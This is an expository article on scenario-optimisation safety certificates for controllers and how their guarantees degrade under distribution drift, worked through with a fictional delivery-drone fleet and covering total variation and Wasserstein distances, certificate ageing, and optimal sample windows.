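# Scenario guarantees when the environment drifts

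## What does a scenario certificate promise, and where does it assume a fixed distribution?

A controller is the part of a machine, usually software, that turns measurements into actions, such as setting a drone's rotor speeds or a building's heating level. Most controllers must keep some quantity within safe limits under conditions nobody can fully predict. Engineers can demand safety under every condition they think possible, which often makes the machine useless, or they can accept a small probability of breaking the limits. A requirement that allows this small probability is called a chance constraint, an idea that dates back to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s.

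Chance constraints are hard to use because the probabilities are rarely known. The scenario approach, which control theorists have developed over the past two decades, instead uses a sample of recorded or simulated realisations of the uncertain conditions, called scenarios. The engineer finds a design that is safe on all the sampled scenarios, and a theorem then bounds the probability that the design will fail on a new one. The theorem assumes that the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Weather, traffic and demand for power all change over the life of a controller, so the bound's usefulness depends on how well it still holds after such changes.

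An imaginary fleet of delivery drones that makes 1,000 flights a day illustrates the problem. A neural network, trained in advance and now fixed, steers the drones. The wind record of each flight is one scenario, and a flight violates the safety requirement if the drone strays more than three metres from its planned path. The controller does not affect the wind, so engineers can replay any recorded wind in a simulator to see what another controller would have done. The example generously assumes that winds on different flights are independent, although two drones flying on the same afternoon share much of their weather. The distribution of the wind changes with the seasons.

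### Scenario programs and the classical bound

Suppose the operator must reserve a band of altitude for the drones. For each of N recorded flights, she writes down the drone's largest deviation from its planned altitude, positive if upward and negative if downward. She then picks the narrowest band that contains all N deviations. This is a small scenario program, which is an optimisation problem (minimise the width) with one constraint per scenario (the band must contain this flight's deviation). The two decision variables are the floor and the ceiling.

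The violation probability V is the probability that a new flight from the same distribution leaves the band. The operator cannot compute V because she does not know the distribution. V is also random, since another N flights would have given her a different band. A guarantee therefore needs two numbers. The tolerance ε is the largest V she will accept. The confidence parameter β is the probability that her N flights happen to vary so much less than usual that V exceeds ε, even though the procedure gave ε as an upper bound. A certificate is the statement that V is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, for a named distribution and time.

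Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved the classical bound. It covers convex programs, in which a mixture of two acceptable designs is always acceptable too. With d decision variables and N independent scenarios,

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d−1.

Here C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. This bound does not depend on the distribution of the scenarios, and it holds with equality for some problems, including the altitude band.

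For the band, d = 2, so with ε = 0.1 the sum has two terms, 0.9^N + N × 0.1 × 0.9^(N−1). The sum is 0.000101 at N = 112, just above the limit β = 0.0001, and 0.000092 at N = 113. So 113 flights are enough to certify that at most one new flight in ten will leave the band. An earlier bound, C(N,d)(1−ε)^(N−d), would have required 182.

Reducing β increases N much less than reducing ε does. In the same calculation, making β ten thousand times smaller raises N only from 113 to 205, while making ε ten times smaller raises it to 1,171. Calafiore (2016), in *Foundations and Recent Developments in Scenario Optimization*, therefore recommends setting β so low, at 10^−10 for instance, that an engineer has more important risks to consider. A change in the distribution is one of those risks.

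One flight sets the ceiling of the band and another sets the floor, and the operator could delete any of the other 111 without changing the band. A scenario whose removal would change the solution is called a support constraint, and a convex program has at most d of them. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, showed that the number of support constraints, counted after solving, is a good guide to V and often a better one than d. Extensions of this theory cover non-convex problems and learned designs, but *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) warns that finding the support there may require removing scenarios one by one and solving again each time.

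### Testing a controller that already exists

In the band example, the scenarios determined the design, whereas the drones' neural network is trained before the test begins. Treating its training as a scenario program would be impractical under the classical bound. A network with 50,000 weights has d = 50,000, so a tolerance of 0.1 would require more than 500,000 flights even if the problem were convex, which it is not. If the finished network is instead tested on fresh scenarios, the number of flights required does not depend on d.

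The argument is short. If the controller's violation probability is V, the chance that it passes N independent tests without a violation is (1−V)^N. If V were larger than ε, this chance would be below (1−ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Setting e^(−εN) equal to β and solving for ε gives the zero-violation bound: with confidence 1 − β,

V ≤ ln(1/β) / N.

One day of 1,000 flights without a violation, with β = 0.0001, certifies V ≤ 0.0092, which still allows an average of about nine violations a day. To certify a rate of at most one violation in 1,000 flights, the operator needs 9,211 flights without a violation, which takes a little over nine days. A rate of one in 10,000 requires 92,104 such flights, or about three months, and by then the season has changed. Better statistics cannot shorten this by much, because, as *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*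 (2026) shows, random sampling needs on the order of 1/ν samples to detect a violation rate of ν at all.

A record with a few violations still yields a certificate, but a looser one. In *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems from Input-Output Data*, Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) give the general form, which sets δ so that V or fewer violations would occur with probability exactly β, where V is the number of failed tests. With one violation in 1,000 flights, the certified level rises from 0.0092 to about 0.0117.

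Lefringhausen and colleagues also state that the short argument requires that nobody used the test scenarios to design or adjust the controller. Their own method generates scenarios from a model, so it can easily produce extra ones for testing. An operator who relies on real flights has a limited number, and any flight kept for testing can't be used for design. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, consider it a main attraction of scenario design that the same data can be used both to choose a solution and to judge it. For a large trained network, keeping separate test data is usually the better choice.

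### Where the proofs need one distribution

The zero-violation bound assumes a fixed distribution in two places. First, the expression (1−V)^N uses a single V, which is correct only if every tested flight had the same probability of a violation. Second, the conclusion applies the same V to the next flight. If the wind changes, flight i has its own probability V_i, and the chance of a clean record becomes a product of N different factors, none of which contains the next flight's probability.

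Campi and Garatti's proof for designs has more steps, all of which appear in the band example. Among N flights, the supporting pair is the two that set the band's floor and ceiling. There are C(N,2) possible pairs. Because the flights are independent draws from one distribution, each pair is equally likely to be the supporting pair, so it is enough to study flights 1 and 2. Let α be the violation probability of the band that these two flights define. They are the supporting pair exactly when the other N − 2 flights all fall inside their band, which has probability (1−α)^(N−2).

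The probabilities of all the pairs must add up to one, whatever the number of flights. Campi and Garatti show that this pins down the distribution of α completely: the probability that α is at most a equals a² (a^d in general). The bound then follows from adding up the cases in which α exceeds ε:

P(V > ε) = C(N,2) ∫ (1−α)^(N−2) 2α dα, from ε to 1,

and integration by parts turns this into the two terms computed above. Identical distributions enter when all pairs get the same probability, again when each of the remaining N − 2 flights gets the same factor 1 − α, and once more when α stands for the risk on a future flight. Different proofs are needed for scenarios with unequal distributions.

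*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives a shorter argument, which adds the future scenario to the sample before solving anything. Adding one future flight to the 113 recorded ones makes 114. The new flight can fall outside the old band only if it would set the floor or the ceiling of the band for all 114. Two flights set those limits, and if the 114 are interchangeable, the newest is one of the two with probability 2/114. The expected violation probability is therefore 1.75%. For a convex program in general, with d decision variables and N recorded scenarios, it is at most d/(N+1).

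Scenarios are interchangeable, or "exchangeable" in statistics, if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. This condition is weaker than being independent and identically distributed, and O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, note that it suffices for some of the results. Seasonal change violates even this weaker condition. In autumn the newest flight is the most likely to set a record, so the joint distribution depends on the order of the flights.

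For example, suppose the recorded altitude departures are spread evenly between −1 and 1 metre, but the next flight's departure is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5 metres. The band cannot extend beyond ±1 metre, so the next flight leaves it with probability at least one third. The certificate from 113 flights put this probability at no more than 0.1, with 99.99% confidence. A million flights from the calmer season would have given a smaller ε, but the true probability would still be at least one third.

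Campi and colleagues, who developed the theory, call its assumption of independent and identically distributed data "limiting" and suggest ways to live with it. Data may be close enough to identically distributed over a short time window, or once the seasonal trend is removed. For data that depend on one another, they suggest keeping only the forecast errors. Drone operators could try these methods on wind data, although forecasts may be worse in the stormy months. Current software still relies on the same assumption. The certificates in *Scen-Opt*, a toolbox for convex scenario programs by Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), are stated for independent and identically distributed scenarios. In learned control, *L₁-DRAC* (2025) holds that training and deployment will seldom share a distribution in practice.

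### Measuring the change

To say how far a distribution has moved, one needs a distance between distributions. Two are in common use, and both appear in the survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a field that plans for the worst distribution near a reference one. Suppose the drones meet three kinds of wind, in these proportions:

| | Calm (4 m/s) | Breezy (10 m/s) | Stormy (16 m/s) |
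|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Autumn | 60% | 28% | 12% |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. Here the difference is largest for the event "not calm", which has probability 0.30 in summer and 0.40 in autumn, so the distance is 0.10.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Ten per cent of the mass has to leave "calm", with 3% moving up by 6 m/s and 7% by 12 m/s, so the distance is 0.03 × 6 + 0.07 × 12 = 1.02 m/s.

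Total variation distance can be large when Wasserstein distance is small. If every flight met a wind of exactly 8.0 m/s last week and exactly 8.1 m/s this week, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, while the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 m/s. Total variation applies directly to the probability of a violation, since a violation is an event. Wasserstein distance accounts for how close wind speeds are to each other, but using it requires knowing how sensitive the drone's path is to the wind. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance for controllers that meet different disturbances in deployment than in training.

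Different forms of change also call for different remedies. Under gradual drift, the distribution moves by at most a fixed amount from one sample to the next, written Δ in total variation and ω in Wasserstein distance. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) studies a setting of this type, where the samples are independent, each has its own distribution, and the next-period distribution is not too far from the past ones. If the summer and autumn winds in the table are 100 days apart, then 100,000 flights separate them, and a steady drift between them has Δ = 0.000001 and ω of about 0.00001 m/s per flight. These steps are too small to notice from one day to the next, but they add up, so a certificate loses validity as it ages.

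An abrupt change is a single jump in the distribution. If the company moves its depot from an inland town to the coast, its old wind records are for the wrong place. The distribution may be steady before and after the move, so the operator's main task is to identify when the jump happened and discard the earlier data.

Under arbitrary change, the next distribution can differ from the last by any amount. In an extreme case, an opponent picks the worst wind for each flight. Past flights then imply nothing about V for the next one, so any guarantee must concern something else, such as the long-run violation frequency of a controller that keeps correcting itself.

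## What happens to an existing certificate when the distribution moves?

Suppose the drone operator certifies her neural network once, in late summer, and never tests it again. The network stays the same, and so does the set of winds that push the drone more than three metres off its path. But those winds become more common as autumn approaches, so a certificate that was correct when she issued it may no longer be.

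*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives a small example with simulated stock prices. On day 725, the paper's test certified that the chance of losing more than 2.3% in a day had been below 5%. The chance was still below 5% that day, but it rose above 5% again later in the run.

### The ageing bound

Let A be the set of winds that cause a violation, P₀ the distribution of winds when the operator certifies the network, and P_t the distribution t flights later. The violation probabilities at the two times are V₀ = P₀(A) and V_t = P_t(A). By definition, the probability of an event such as A differs between P₀ and P_t by at most their total variation distance (TV), so

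V_t ≤ V₀ + TV(P₀, P_t).

If the distribution moves by at most Δ per flight, it moves by at most tΔ over t flights. A certificate that V₀ is at most ε₀ therefore implies

V_t ≤ ε₀ + tΔ.

This is the ageing bound. A probability cannot exceed 1, so *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) caps its own drift bounds at 1.

The bound also follows from a second definition of total variation, which *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) gives alongside the first. If we pair each autumn flight with a summer flight so that as many pairs as possible have the same wind, the total variation distance is the share of pairs whose winds differ. Two flights with the same wind have the same outcome, so any extra violations in autumn must come from those pairs.

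Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, prove a theorem of the same form for a different problem. Optimisation software often finds the best answer long before it can prove that no better one exists. Clarke and Stellato train a neural network to predict when the software can stop, and use past problems to set the stopping rule. With 95% probability, the answer to a new problem from the same distribution is within 0.1% of the best. If the new problems come from a distribution within total variation distance ρ of the original, the guaranteed probability falls by ρ, so for ρ = 0.02 it is 93%.

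The ageing bound does not cover changes in A itself. If the rotors wear out, the same wind pushes the drone further, and V rises. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. When the correct answers changed but the inputs kept their distribution, comparing old and new inputs did not help correct the classifier. The drone operator could include rotor wear in each scenario, but Δ would then have to limit the change in wear as well.

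She also needs a value for Δ. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which certifies groups of electric vehicles that act as a battery, notes that provable guarantees are extremely hard to obtain without assuming some link between the old and new distributions. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same additive bound for detectors of AI-written text, notes that a small sample from deployment cannot certify the distance if the new distribution may have any form, so a few new flights would not be enough. The operator might instead take Δ from several years of weather records and assume that the weather will not change faster this autumn than it did in earlier ones.

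### How long an unrenewed certificate lasts

The certificate is usable until the ageing bound reaches the tolerance ε, which takes (ε − ε₀)/Δ flights. If the operator has certified a violation probability ε₀ of 0.5%, her tolerance ε is 1%, and Δ is 0.000001 per flight, the certificate lasts 0.005/0.000001 = 5,000 flights, or five days.

Certifying 0.5% with β = 0.0001 takes 1,843 flights without a violation, so she spends nearly two days testing to get five days of use. The calculation is also slightly too favorable, because it treats all the test winds as coming from the last day's distribution, when the earliest could already be 0.18 percentage points away from it.

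A stricter certificate lasts longer, but not by much. To certify 0.1%, she would need 9,211 test flights, and the certificate would last 9,000 flights, so testing would take longer than the period the certificate covers. Even if she knew the network was perfect in late summer (V₀ = 0), it would lose its 1% guarantee after ten days. After that, she has to renew the certificate or obtain a better bound on the drift.

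Trakas and colleagues allow for a certificate's ageing in the same way. They certify a risk α below their acceptable limit α₀, and use the certificate only while their bound on the increase in risk is at most α₀ − α. In their setting, the robot's own movements also affect the risk, so the bound includes changes in its position and steering as well as in the disturbances. When no certificate is usable, the robot uses a large safety margin known to be safe.

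In their simulations of a robot in a maze, a stricter certificate reduced the robot's use of the fallback margin when the bound on the increase in risk was crude, but increased it when the bound was sharper. The limit α₀ was 30%. With the crude bound, the robot used on average 97% of the margin when 25% was certified and 82% when 20% was certified, because the stricter certificates stayed usable for longer. With the sharper bound, the averages were 52% and 61%. Presumably the stricter test took longer to pass, and the extra allowance helped less because there was less drift to allow for.

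### Why the confidence does not fall with age

The confidence parameter β is the probability that the operator's test flights produced a wrong certificate, meaning that V₀ exceeds ε₀. She drew those flights only once. If V₀ is at most ε₀, the ageing bound follows by arithmetic for all later flights at once, so waiting adds no new chance of error. β therefore stays at 0.0001, while the violation probability she must allow for rises by Δ with every flight.

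Clarke and Stellato likewise show that a shift reduces the guaranteed success rate by ρ but leaves the confidence in it unchanged. Trakas and colleagues prove that one error probability covers all later decisions. But the total error probability grows if the operator issues further certificates from new samples, or if she estimates Δ from data, because the estimate may be too low.

She could choose to account for ageing the other way round, by keeping the certified level fixed and giving up confidence. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives both versions for robots tested in an inaccurate simulator. For the drone certificate, a worked calculation gives these values:

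| Age of certificate | Certified level if β stays at 0.0001 | β if the certified level stays at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.5% | 0.0001 |
| 1 day | 0.6% | 0.0006 |
| 2 days | 0.7% | 0.004 |
| 3 days | 0.8% | 0.025 |
| 4 days | 0.9% | 0.16 |
| 5 days | 1.0% | 1 (no guarantee) |

To claim 0.5% after one day, for example, she needs V₀ to have been at most 0.4%. A network with V₀ just above 0.4% would pass all 1,843 tests with probability about e^(−7.37), or 0.0006. The values in the right-hand column worsen so quickly that it is usually better to let the certified level rise. Accepting a higher β at the start doesn't help much either. With β = 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the same 1,843 flights would give a certificate that lasts a little over six days instead of five.

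All of this applies to certificates for the particular controller in use. Other guarantees hold only on average over the samples that the operator might have drawn, such as the expected violation probability of 1.75% for the altitude band set by 113 flights. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* shows that adding the total variation distance to such an average gives a valid new average. The new average does not limit the violation probability of the one band she actually uses, which may have been well above 1.75% before the distribution moved.

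### Why a small Wasserstein distance is not enough

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that Wasserstein distance, unlike total variation distance, depends on where two distributions differ. It therefore stays small when the wind changes only slightly on every flight, but a small Wasserstein distance does not by itself limit V.

Suppose the wind pushes the drone exactly three metres off its path on every flight. The requirement allows three metres, so V is 0 and every test flight would pass. If the wind then strengthens and adds one millimetre, every flight is a violation and V is 1. The distribution of deviations has moved by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.001 metres, and a shift of a millionth of a metre would have had the same effect. The ageing bound is still correct, but it is useless because the total variation distance is also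 1.

*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) shows that a certificate for the average of some quantity carries over to a new distribution with an error of at most K times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, where K is the fastest rate at which the quantity can change. The drone's deviation may have such a K, but the bound doesn't apply to violations because they jump from "no" to "yes" at three metres.

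It is unusual for every flight to lie exactly on the limit, but optimisation pushes designs towards their limits, and the floor and ceiling of the altitude band each touch a recorded flight. The problem can also arise when probability is not concentrated at one point. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of a density on the interval from 0 to 1 with n ripples, 1 + sin(2πnx). As n grows, the ripples become finer and probability has to move a shorter distance to flatten them, so the Wasserstein distance to the uniform distribution, 1/(2πn), shrinks to zero. The total variation distance stays at 1/π, or about 0.32, for every n.

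If the wind speed can take only a few separate values, a small Wasserstein distance does limit the total variation distance. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves that the Wasserstein distance is at least the total variation distance times the smallest gap between two values. The calm, breezy and stormy winds are 6 m/s apart, so the Wasserstein distance of 1.02 m/s between summer and autumn implies a total variation distance of at most 0.17. The actual distance is 0.10. If the operator recorded wind speed to the nearest 0.1 m/s, the same calculation would give a limit of 10.2, which is useless because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

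She needs a safety margin. If she certifies that the drone stays within 2.5 metres of its path, the wind must push a flight another half metre to cause a violation, and a bound on V follows from that half metre by a lemma.

### Harmful and harmless drift

The ageing bound must hold for every possible set A, so it allows for all of the drift adding to violations, though usually much less of it does. Suppose the network fails on one stormy flight in ten and never in calm or breezy weather, and that the winds within each class stay the same. In summer 5% of flights are stormy, so V is 0.5%. In autumn 12% are, so V is 1.2%, whereas the ageing bound allows 10.5%. If the proportions change steadily over the 100 days between them, V reaches the 1% tolerance after 71 days, whereas the ageing bound reaches it after five.

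The operator could recover much of this difference if she knew more about the network. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* multiplies the total variation distance by the range of the certified quantity. If she knew that the violation rate was at most 10% in each class of wind, V could rise by only 0.1Δ per flight, and the certificate would last 50 days. She would have to test the network in storms to establish the 10% limit, and storms are rare in summer.

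She could also measure the drift in the drone's deviations instead of in the wind. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the fact that a safety score computed from the data cannot shift further than the data do. If the wind turns from west to north and the drone copes equally well with both, the distribution of winds may change completely while the distribution of deviations stays the same. However, this drift rate applies to only one controller, so the operator would have to estimate it again after retraining the network.

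Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift benign if it lowers the risk or raises it by no more than a tolerance chosen in advance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a similar criterion, an excessive loss of performance. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's examples, a classifier separates two groups of points, and the share of the first group falls from 70% to 30%, a total variation distance of 0.40. A classifier with its boundary midway between the groups misclassifies 2.3% of the points in each, so its error rate stays at 2.3%, whereas the additive bound would allow it to reach 42.3%.

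*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) shows that the visible size of a change can be a poor predictor of the harm it does. The experiments used a drone trained to avoid obstacles using depth images. When the layout of the obstacles was altered while barely changing the drone's average performance, two standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while a detector based on the drone's performance flagged 0.1%. In tests with a real drone, wind from a fan at up to about 5 m/s worsened performance, although the wind was not visible in the depth images.

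Drift can also make a controller safer. If the operator certifies the network in autumn and the weather then returns to its summer pattern, V falls from 1.2% to 0.5%, but the ageing bound still rises. This is because total variation distance counts changes in either direction: when one event becomes less likely, its opposite becomes more likely. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* therefore uses a one-sided distance, which counts only shifts towards higher cost. If stronger wind always pushes the drone further, this distance is at most 0.10 from summer to autumn and zero from autumn to summer. It can still be pessimistic, because it covers every cost limit, not just the relevant one. In a simulation of a running robot, reducing the randomness of the starting position made the certificate more reliable, although the theory predicted that it would become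 less reliable.

*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* points out that when drift recurs, as it does with the seasons, old data can be close to current conditions again. The ageing bound for the drones is 37% after a year, but if next summer's winds have the same distribution as this summer's and the drones have not changed, the original 0.5% bound is valid again.

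A certificate that holds under several shifts may still fail under another. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested a method that lets robots decline to act, with a target of at most 5% violations. The median violation rate stayed between 3.8% and 4.4% under three kinds of shift, but it rose to 5.4% when the noise went just outside the range used for calibration and to 8.7% when it went well beyond. The paper recommends calibrating over a slightly wider range of noise than deployment is likely to involve. For the drone operator, that would mean including some stormier winds than she expects.

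## How many past samples should a certificate use when the drift rate is known?

The operator's 1,843 clean tests took nearly two days, and her certificate did not account for the drift during that time. A longer record contains more evidence, but more of it is out of date. If she knows the drift rate Δ, she can calculate how many of the most recent tests to use.

### The best window for a fixed controller

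The following worked calculation extends the zero-violation bound to a drifting wind. Let V be the violation probability on the next flight. The distribution has moved by at most iΔ since the flight i places back, so that flight had a violation probability of at least V − iΔ. Over the last N flights, these probabilities add up to at least NV − ΔN(N+1)/2, and the chance that all N tests pass is at most e raised to minus this sum. Setting that chance equal to β and solving for V gives, with confidence 1 − β,

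V ≤ ln(1/β)/N + Δ(N+1)/2.

The first term is the bound for a fixed distribution. The second is the average distance the wind distribution can have drifted between a test and the next flight.

Suppose the operator now plans to renew her certificate regularly. Every renewal brings a new chance of error, so she lowers β from 0.0001 to 0.000001. With Δ = 0.000001 as before, the bound gives these values:

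| Window length N | First term (limited evidence) | Second term (drift) | Certified level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.38% | 0.05% | 1.43% |
| 2,500 | 0.55% | 0.13% | 0.68% |
| 5,257 | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.53% |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| 30,000 | 0.05% | 1.50% | 1.55% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 5.00% | 5.01% |

The bound is lowest where its two terms are equal, at about N = √(2 ln(1/β)/Δ), which is 5,257 flights or a little over five days. The certified level there is about √(2Δ ln(1/β)), or 0.53%. A window half or twice as long raises the level by only a quarter, to 0.66%, so N need not be exact, though the bound still requires the correct value of Δ.

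An older flight belongs in the window only if including it lowers the bound. The bound is a ratio, with ln(1/β) plus the distances of all the test winds in the numerator and N in the denominator. Including one more flight adds its distance to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which lowers the ratio only if that distance is smaller than the current bound. At the best window length, the oldest flight is 5,257 steps back, so its distance is 0.53%, the same as the certified level.

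The method also works if the drift is uneven. Suppose the company moved its depot 3,000 flights ago and the winds at the two sites have nothing in common. Every flight before the move is at a distance of 1, far above any useful bound, so the window should stop at the move. The 3,000 flights since then give a certified bound of 0.61%.

The bound also corrects the earlier certificate. With β = 0.0001, 1,843 clean tests certify 0.59% instead of 0.5%, and the certificate reaches the 1% tolerance after about four days instead of five. The best window for that β is 4,292 flights, which certifies 0.43% and keeps the certificate within tolerance for 5.7 days.

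### A floor that more data cannot lower

With a fixed distribution, the operator can certify any level if she waits long enough. Drift limits the level she can certify, however long she waits. Suppose the network never failed until 5,257 flights ago, and its violation probability has since risen by 0.000001 with every flight. The next flight now has a violation probability of 0.53%, yet the chance of a clean record over the whole period is still about one in a million. A ten-year record would be just as likely to be clean, because the network never failed before the rise began. No method that uses only passes and failures can rule this case out with more than about 99.9999% confidence, so at that confidence it cannot certify a level much below 0.53%.

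To certify 0.1% with the same β, the operator would need Δ below about 0.000000036. The change from summer to autumn winds, a total variation distance of 0.10, would have to take seven and a half years instead of 100 days.

She can reduce Δ by flying more often, because Δ measures drift per flight and the weather changes at the same rate however many flights she makes. If she doubles the number of test flights per day, Δ halves and the floor falls by a factor of √2. *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) points out that drift bounds can be read as saying how often to take samples. Its example is an assembly line whose machines slowly go out of alignment, where inspecting a product is expensive or destroys it. For the drones, certifying 0.1% would take about 28,000 flights a day. These flights would also have to be independent, which is hard to believe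 when they all go through the same day's weather.

The 0.53% figure also holds only if all 5,257 tests pass. A network that fails on one flight in 10,000 has a 59% chance of passing them all. If it fails on one flight in 1,000, which is well below the level she wants to certify, the chance is only about 0.5%. Most real controllers will therefore need a bound that allows some failures.

### When some tests fail

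Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, provides such a bound even if the tests have different violation probabilities. If k of the last N tests fail, then with confidence 1 − β,

V ≤ k/N + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) + Δ(N+1)/2.

The statistical uncertainty now shrinks like 1/√N instead of 1/N, so halving it takes four times as many tests, and the operator has to accept a longer window and more drift. The best N is about (ln(1/β)/(2Δ²))^(1/3), which is 19,045 flights in this example. The certified level is then 2.9 percentage points above the observed failure rate.

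The difference arises because a clean record is unusually informative. If V were 1%, a run of 5,257 passes would be almost impossible. If the operator sees failures in 5% of her tests, the true rate could easily be 4.8% or 5.2%, and she needs a long record to tell these apart. The margin therefore depends on the cube root of Δ, so drift has to be eight times slower to halve it. The clean-record floor depends on the square root of Δ and halves when drift is four times slower.

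Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for a failure rate of 0.5% as for a rate of 50%, even though the lower rate is less uncertain. Chernoff's inequality is sharper because it accounts for the low rate. When 0.5% of the tests fail, it reduces the margin to about 0.9 percentage points, using a window of roughly 7,500 flights.

### Choosing a rule from drifting data

So far the controller was fixed before the tests. If the operator also uses recent flights to choose a design, she needs enough data to choose correctly, which makes the same trade-off more severe. Learning theorists have studied this version since the early 1990s, mostly for rules that sort conditions into two classes, such as safe and unsafe winds for a drone.

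Their bounds depend on the richness of the set of candidate rules, measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "safe below c metres per second", with c free, have d = 1. They can label a single wind speed either way, but no choice of c makes the lower of two speeds unsafe and the higher one safe.

Helmbold and Long assume that the distribution of conditions stays fixed while the correct rule changes. In the drone example, the rotors wear out but the wind distribution stays the same. Between one sample and the next, the correct label changes with probability at most Δ. Their method takes the most recent N samples, finds the candidate rule that mislabels the fewest of them, and uses it to label the next one.

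The proof balances two requirements on the window length N. The rule that will be correct for the next sample disagrees with a share of about NΔ/2 of the past labels in the window, so at least one candidate rule makes few mistakes there. For an error rate of ε on the next sample, this share must be well below ε, which limits N to the order of ε/Δ. The window must also contain enough samples that no rule with an error rate above ε looks good by luck, which takes on the order of d/ε samples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Both requirements can be met only if Δ is at most on the order of ε²/d, so the achievable error rate is about √(dΔ).

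A standard theorem would have required d/ε² samples, because it guarantees an accurate estimate of every candidate's error rate. Helmbold and Long needed fewer because they showed only that bad candidates make too many mistakes. This was enough because they assumed that a perfect rule exists at each moment, even though that rule changes over time.

They also proved that no method can do much better, and illustrated the argument with a water truck. The truck drives at constant speed along a dusty road and is either spraying or empty, with equal probability. Every minute, an observer has to guess whether a randomly picked point on the road is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry, but the observer has only an even chance of guessing correctly the first time a point is picked behind it. With d trucks on d roads, the observer has to learn about each truck separately. After t minutes, the trucks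 have passed a share tΔ of all the road, and on average about t²Δ/(2d) of the points picked so far were behind any given truck when they were picked. The observer therefore can't tell whether most of the trucks are spraying until t is about √(d/Δ), by which time the uncertain stretch covers about √(dΔ) of the road.

*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) restates this limit with its constant. No method can guarantee an error rate of ε when the drift is e⁴ε²/d or more. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.000001, this means no method can guarantee an error rate below 0.043%. The paper also credits later work by Long with removing the logarithm from the achievable rate, so √(dΔ) is correct up to a constant factor. For drift that is known but uneven, it gives a window formula of the same form as the one for the drones, which adds the average drift over the window to a term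 that shrinks as the window grows.

The error bound also has a floor when the correct rule stays fixed and only the conditions drift. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) shows that the bound at first falls like d/t after t samples, then settles at a level proportional to d^(2/3)√Δ. Even a fixed rule can't be learned perfectly, because drift keeps bringing in conditions that were rare or absent before, and old samples contain little information about them. The drone operator could have a perfect record of which summer winds are safe, for example, and still know nothing about autumn storms.

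### When no rule is perfect

Often no candidate rule is right every time. For example, a wind record may leave out gusts that matter, so two flights with the same record can have different outcomes. The aim is then to do nearly as well as the best candidate. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) shows that a method can come within ε of the best candidate if Δ is at most of order ε³/d, up to a logarithmic factor. It also shows that no method can do this unless Δ is at most of order ε³/d. Helmbold and Long had already found the same achievable rate in a related setting and wondered whether it could be improved.

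The cube root has the same cause as in the tests with failures. Two imperfect rules may both fail on about 5% of flights, and telling which is better to within ε takes on the order of d/ε² samples, while drift still limits the window to about ε/Δ. A worked calculation for d = 10 and Δ = 0.000001, leaving out constants and logarithms, shows how much this matters:

| | A perfect rule exists | No rule is perfect |
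|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty after N samples | d/N | √(d/N) |
| Best window | √(d/Δ), or 3,200 samples | (d/Δ²)^(1/3), or 21,500 samples |
| Floor | error of √(dΔ), or 0.3% | (dΔ)^(1/3), or 2.2%, above the best rule |

These bounds are too loose to be useful for large learned controllers. With d = 50,000 and the same drift, the two floors would be 22% and 37% before constant factors. Testing a finished network on fresh scenarios avoids the dependence on d, as it did without drift.

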